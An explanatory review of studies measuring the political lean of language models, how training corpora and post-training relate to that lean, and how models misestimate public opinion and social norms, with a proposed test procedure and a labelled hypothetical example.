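Many tests show a model political statements and record whether it agrees. The political compass, a popular online test, has 62 statements and converts the answers into a social score and an economic score. Each score runs from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for liberal or left-wing answers.

A model's answer can change with the wording because the model assigns a probability to each possible reply, and those probabilities depend on the whole prompt. Some models also tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Suppose a model agrees both that childcare should be free and that parents should pay for it. A test would place the model on the left if it included only the first statement and on the right if it included only the second.

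To reduce this problem, Ceron and colleagues test each statement in 72 ways. Their 239 statements come from websites that help European voters choose a party. They combine six versions of each statement, including a negation and a reversed form, with 12 sets of instructions. They sample 30 answers to every combination, or 2,160 per statement, and average the results into a stance from −1 to 1 on each of eight policy issues. A stance near zero can mean that the model answered inconsistently or that it took firm but opposite positions on different statements.

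Averaging across issues can also hide extreme positions, because a model that is far left on one issue and far right on another can have the same average as one that is moderate on both. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were closest overall to US voters who call themselves strong Democrats, but even the most moderate models took strongly partisan positions on some issues.

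People also rarely ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so *IssueBench* (2025) measures the stances models take when they respond to realistic writing requests. On 20 issues in US politics, every model leaned towards the Democrats. On 10 of them, the models were more extreme than either party's voters, usually in a progressive direction. For example, Democratic voters were almost evenly split on the death penalty, but all the models opposed it. The study couldn't determine the cause, but it suggests that a model trained to encourage fairness and kindness might support same-sex marriage for that reason, rather than because Democrats do.

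### An early experiment with Reddit and news

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested whether partisan text changes a model's political lean. They continued pretraining two 2019 models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on six corpora of similar size. Three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political subreddits, and three from left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news outlets. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it a political statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

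Training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text changed the social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by an average of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that political discussion on social media focuses on social controversies, while news covers more economics.

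The published Reddit average of 1.60 is hard to interpret. A single 6-point shift would bring the average size of three shifts to at least 2, so 1.60 must be some other kind of average. If shifts to the left and right partly cancelled out, it understates how much Reddit text moved the model.

All of the experiment's social media text came from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community. The results therefore can't show what text from X or Facebook would do, though they are sometimes taken as evidence about social media in general. The researchers also used a classifier to remove potentially hateful posts, so abuse is unlikely to explain the shifts. The results do show that fairly civil text from human-run communities can change a model's lean.

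RoBERTa didn't become increasingly partisan with more text and more passes through it, and its scores stayed well short of the extremes. However, most versions trained on text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 ended up further from the political centre than those trained on earlier text.

Political lean also affected other tasks. After both versions were trained to detect hate speech, the one exposed to left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 on posts attacking Black people, and the one exposed to right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0. On posts attacking white people, the first scored 85.1 and the second 86.9. These differences are small but could matter to a forum that uses such a model to help its moderators.

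### The political balance of open corpora

Current models are much larger and go through extensive post-training, so Feng's experiment is mainly of historical interest. Ceron and colleagues studied more recent models by comparing their political lean with their training text. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

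| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
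| Preference pairs | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, though at least 93 per cent of the documents in each were neutral. The true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher, because the classifier found only 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles labelled by people, compared with 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

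Ceron and colleagues also checked the pretraining and midtraining data without using the classifier's left and right labels. They matched political documents to 94 news outlets of known leaning, and between 80 and 86 per cent of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weak evidence that the data leans left, because 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would still get 79 per cent of its matched documents from left-leaning outlets.

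The ratios also don't measure how far a corpus differs from public opinion, which would require a survey. They don't separate forum posts from news articles either, so they can't show which type of site causes the imbalance.

### What a correlation over eight issues can't establish

To compare datasets with models, Ceron and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini label the documents' positions on the same eight policy issues, which include immigration and environmental protection. They then calculated a score for each issue:

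stance of a dataset = (supporting − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting + opposing documents)

In The Pile, for example, 1,061 sampled documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, giving a stance of 0.54. The four datasets used for pretraining and midtraining had very similar patterns across the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96. Their developers had filtered them differently, so changing the filter may have little effect on the overall political direction of a large web corpus.

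The models' stances were also similar to those of their training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs, but five of them involved versions of Olmo 3. For Falcon 2 the correlation was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.98). For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

With only eight issues, a single unusual one can change the result a lot, which is why Falcon 2's interval is so wide. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the opinions are. If a model's stance on every issue were half as strong as its corpus's, the correlation would still be 1.

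The similarity between corpora is a bigger problem. Olmo 3's base model, the version before post-training, had a correlation of 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 had a correlation of 0.953 with The Pile. From these two figures alone, it is possible to work out the lowest correlation that Olmo 3 could have with The Pile:

0.92 × 0.953 − √((1 − 0.92²) × (1 − 0.953²)) ≈ 0.76

Olmo 3 would therefore match The Pile closely even though The Pile wasn't part of its training data. A high correlation is consistent with a model learning its politics from its corpus, but it can't show that this corpus influenced the model, let alone that one community within it did. Ceron and colleagues say their correlations don't establish causation.

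A causal test has to change the training text and keep everything else the same. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) did this by further training one copy of Qwen3-8B on political text from Wikipedia and another on matching text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok. It then measured how often each copy adopted a user's position in a debate. The Wikipedia copy was 13.1 percentage points more likely to adopt the positions of left-wing users than those of right-wing users. The Grokipedia copy was 1.2 points less likely to adopt the positions of left-wing users than those of right-wing users.

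Changing the training text can therefore change a model's lean considerably. But this experiment compared text written by volunteers with text written by a language model, and neither encyclopedia has a feed ranked by engagement.

### What post-training changed

Political documents made up 2.5 per cent of the Olmo 3 post-training data, compared with an average of 5.4 per cent across the pretraining and midtraining datasets, but they were more one-sided. Stances in the instruction examples were significantly stronger than in the earlier data on five of the eight issues, including social welfare and environmental protection, and those in the preference pairs were significantly stronger on three.

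Olmo 3's stances pointed in the same direction at every stage and mostly became stronger after pretraining. Their correlation with the stances in its training data rose only slightly, from 0.92 for the base model and Dolma 3 to 0.96 after instruction tuning. This suggests the general pattern was already present after pretraining. Some of the increase in strength may come from the test itself. Base models are bad at following instructions, so they answer inconsistently, and inconsistent answers average out towards zero.

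Many of the political documents in the post-training data seem to be chatbot replies that discourage stereotypes or call for respect and inclusion. A classifier may label such replies as left-leaning even if the developers only wanted a polite assistant. Anyone testing the effect of forum text should therefore test the model before and after post-training. If a lean appears only afterwards, the forum text is probably not the main cause.

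### How to test for a distorted norm

A model can have a strong lean and still know what the public thinks, so testing for a distorted norm needs a different procedure:

1. Choose questions from a recent representative survey, preferably one whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Otherwise, the model may have memorised the answers.
2. Ask the model what percentage of a named population would give each answer, using the survey's own wording and date.
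3. Repeat each question with several phrasings of the instructions, and average the answers.
4. Subtract the survey result from the model's estimate.
5. Measure how common the same view is in the training text, counting each post once and then each author once.
6. Give the same questions to the original model and to a copy trained on comparison text.
7. Include some neutral questions, such as what share of adults own a dog.

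Asking a model what percentage of a group would give each answer usually works better than having it play individual voters. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared the two methods in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using GPT-4o mini and 84 questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 combinations of question and group. Asking directly for the distribution of answers was more accurate in 77 per cent of these combinations. When the model played 20 members of a group, all 20 often chose the same answer.

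The question must also specify whether it is about what people believe or what they think others believe. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of 125 countries in which 69 per cent of people were willing to give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change. Respondents thought only 43 per cent of others would. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was given each country's true level of willingness, it predicted these mistaken guesses to within about 5 percentage points on average. A model can therefore describe a common misperception accurately without sharing it. The prompt should ask how people would describe their own views.

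In a hypothetical example, researchers want to know what share of voters would avoid a neighbour because of how that neighbour votes. They train one copy of a model on posts from a platform's chronological feeds and another on posts from its ranked feeds, then ask the original model and both copies to estimate the survey result.

| Source of the figure (all invented) | Left-wing voters | Right-wing voters |
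|---|---|---|
| Representative survey | 12% | 10% |
| Chronological posts that take a position | 33% | 31% |
| Ranked posts that take a position | 45% | 43% |
| Original model | 24% | 22% |
| Model trained on chronological posts | 29% | 27% |
| Model trained on ranked posts | 33% | 31% |

For left-wing voters, the model trained on ranked posts is wrong by 21 percentage points. That error has three parts:

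(24 − 12) + (29 − 24) + (33 − 29) = 12 + 5 + 4 = 21

The original model was already wrong by 12 points. Further training on the platform's posts added 5 points, and using ranked instead of chronological posts added another 4. If the researchers had tested only the final model, they might have blamed the ranker for the whole error. The errors are the same size for right-wing voters, so a test of political lean could easily miss them.

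With 1,000 left-wing respondents, the survey's margin of error would be about 2 points. This uncertainty affects the estimate of the original model's error but not the comparisons between models, because all the models are measured against the same survey. The 4-point difference could still be due to chance in training, so the researchers would need to repeat the training runs.

Measuring the training text helps to explain the errors. Here, the estimates moved towards the share of posts that expressed the view but stayed well below it, so the models didn't just reproduce that share. If the estimates had risen without a similar pattern in the posts, another possible explanation would be that training had damaged the model's ability to estimate percentages of any kind, which would also make its answers about dog ownership worse. General damage of this kind might partly explain the large changes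 in personality scores that Xing and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B.

### How models misjudge other people

Models are good at predicting how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviour. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked 555 Americans to rate the appropriateness of behaviours such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were, and GPT-5's were closer than those of 97.8 per cent of participants. The comparison favours the models, because they were asked to predict the average while participants gave their own opinions, and a participant with unusual opinions might still have known what most people think.

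The models also made some of the same odd mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 estimated that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.7, but the actual average was 6.4. People may have been thinking of Bibles and hymn books.

Models do worse at comparing countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against ratings from 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size and were bad at identifying which societies would be more accepting of a given behaviour.

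With political parties, models usually make the opposite mistake and exaggerate the differences. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, asked models to place the Republican and Democratic parties on scales for issues such as health insurance. They compared the placements with the positions that each party's supporters chose for themselves, using a measure of exaggeration, γ:

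estimated Republican position = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means the estimate is exactly right, and a positive γ means it is exaggerated. People who answered the same questions had an average γ of 0.44, while the six models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, with GPT-4 at 0.89. Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3 on a 7-point scale. People would typically place the Republican Party at 5.9, and GPT-4 would place it at 6.8.

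Part of this may not be a mistake, because a party's politicians can be more extreme than its voters. But that doesn't explain why models exaggerated more than people did. The results also varied a lot between questions, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

Newer models exaggerate too, at least when they play individual voters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three models by giving them descriptions of real survey respondents, including age, race and party, and having the models answer as those people. The table shows the results for one survey as multiples of the human figures, so 1 is a perfect match.

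| Measure | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The most capable of the three, GPT-6.1 Sol, did worst on every measure. The Democrats and Republicans it simulated were more than twice as far apart as the real ones, and each party's members were too similar. This survey's respondents were online workers, not a representative sample. But Qwen and Gemma also exaggerated the gap by 39 and 56 per cent on a nationally representative survey.

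Role-play may make models look less informed than they are. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Gong and colleagues, 2026), simulated Americans disliked the other party more than real survey respondents did. The gap shrank when the researchers removed party identification from the descriptions of the simulated people, and removing more details brought the simulated dislike below the real level. Part of the exaggeration may therefore be a response to the party label in the prompt.

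Models can also underestimate how often people have contact with political opponents. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared model-generated social networks with the contacts survey respondents reported. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5 72B gave Democratic voters too many Democratic contacts and Republican voters too few Democratic contacts. This supports the concern that Larooij and Törnberg's simulated users may have avoided political opponents more than real people do.

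Direct questions can also produce large errors. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) examined predictions that models made during the 2024 US presidential campaign. All nine model configurations overestimated the share of voters with a favourable view of Kamala Harris. Their median estimate was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both directions. Giving models web search didn't reliably help. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompt asked how voters would answer after the election, while the polls took place before it and some surveyed all adults, not only voters.

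Gong and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini's estimates of average opinion were less accurate for conservative groups than for moderates, by about 5 to 7 per cent of the response scale. For liberal groups, the extra error was about 1 per cent.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) examined how models expect people to react when someone breaks a social rule. Open models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27 per cent and gossip about distant acquaintances by up to 66 per cent. Closed models instead overestimated contempt, by up to 18 per cent. Training on a lot of online outrage might cause errors like these, but so might training on novels and news, which also overrepresent conflict.

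None of these studies traced a model's errors to text from a ranked platform. Parikh and colleagues suggest that training data may overrepresent some online communities, but they also propose other causes, such as safety training and the shortage of text about Harris as a candidate. Any explanation should also account for why models exaggerate differences between parties but understate those between countries. People write a lot about how Democrats and Republicans differ, and probably much less about whether Algerians and Saudis feel differently about reading a newspaper around other people. If that is the reason, any political writing could cause the exaggeration, whether or not an algorithm ranked it.

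Researchers could start by running a norm test on the DataDecide models trained with and without Reddit text. These small models have had no post-training, so they may not answer survey questions sensibly. Researchers could instead give them an unfinished sentence, such as "Out of 100 American adults, the number who would avoid a neighbour over politics is", and compare the probabilities the models assign to different numbers. To test the effect of ranking, they would first need models trained on paired feeds.
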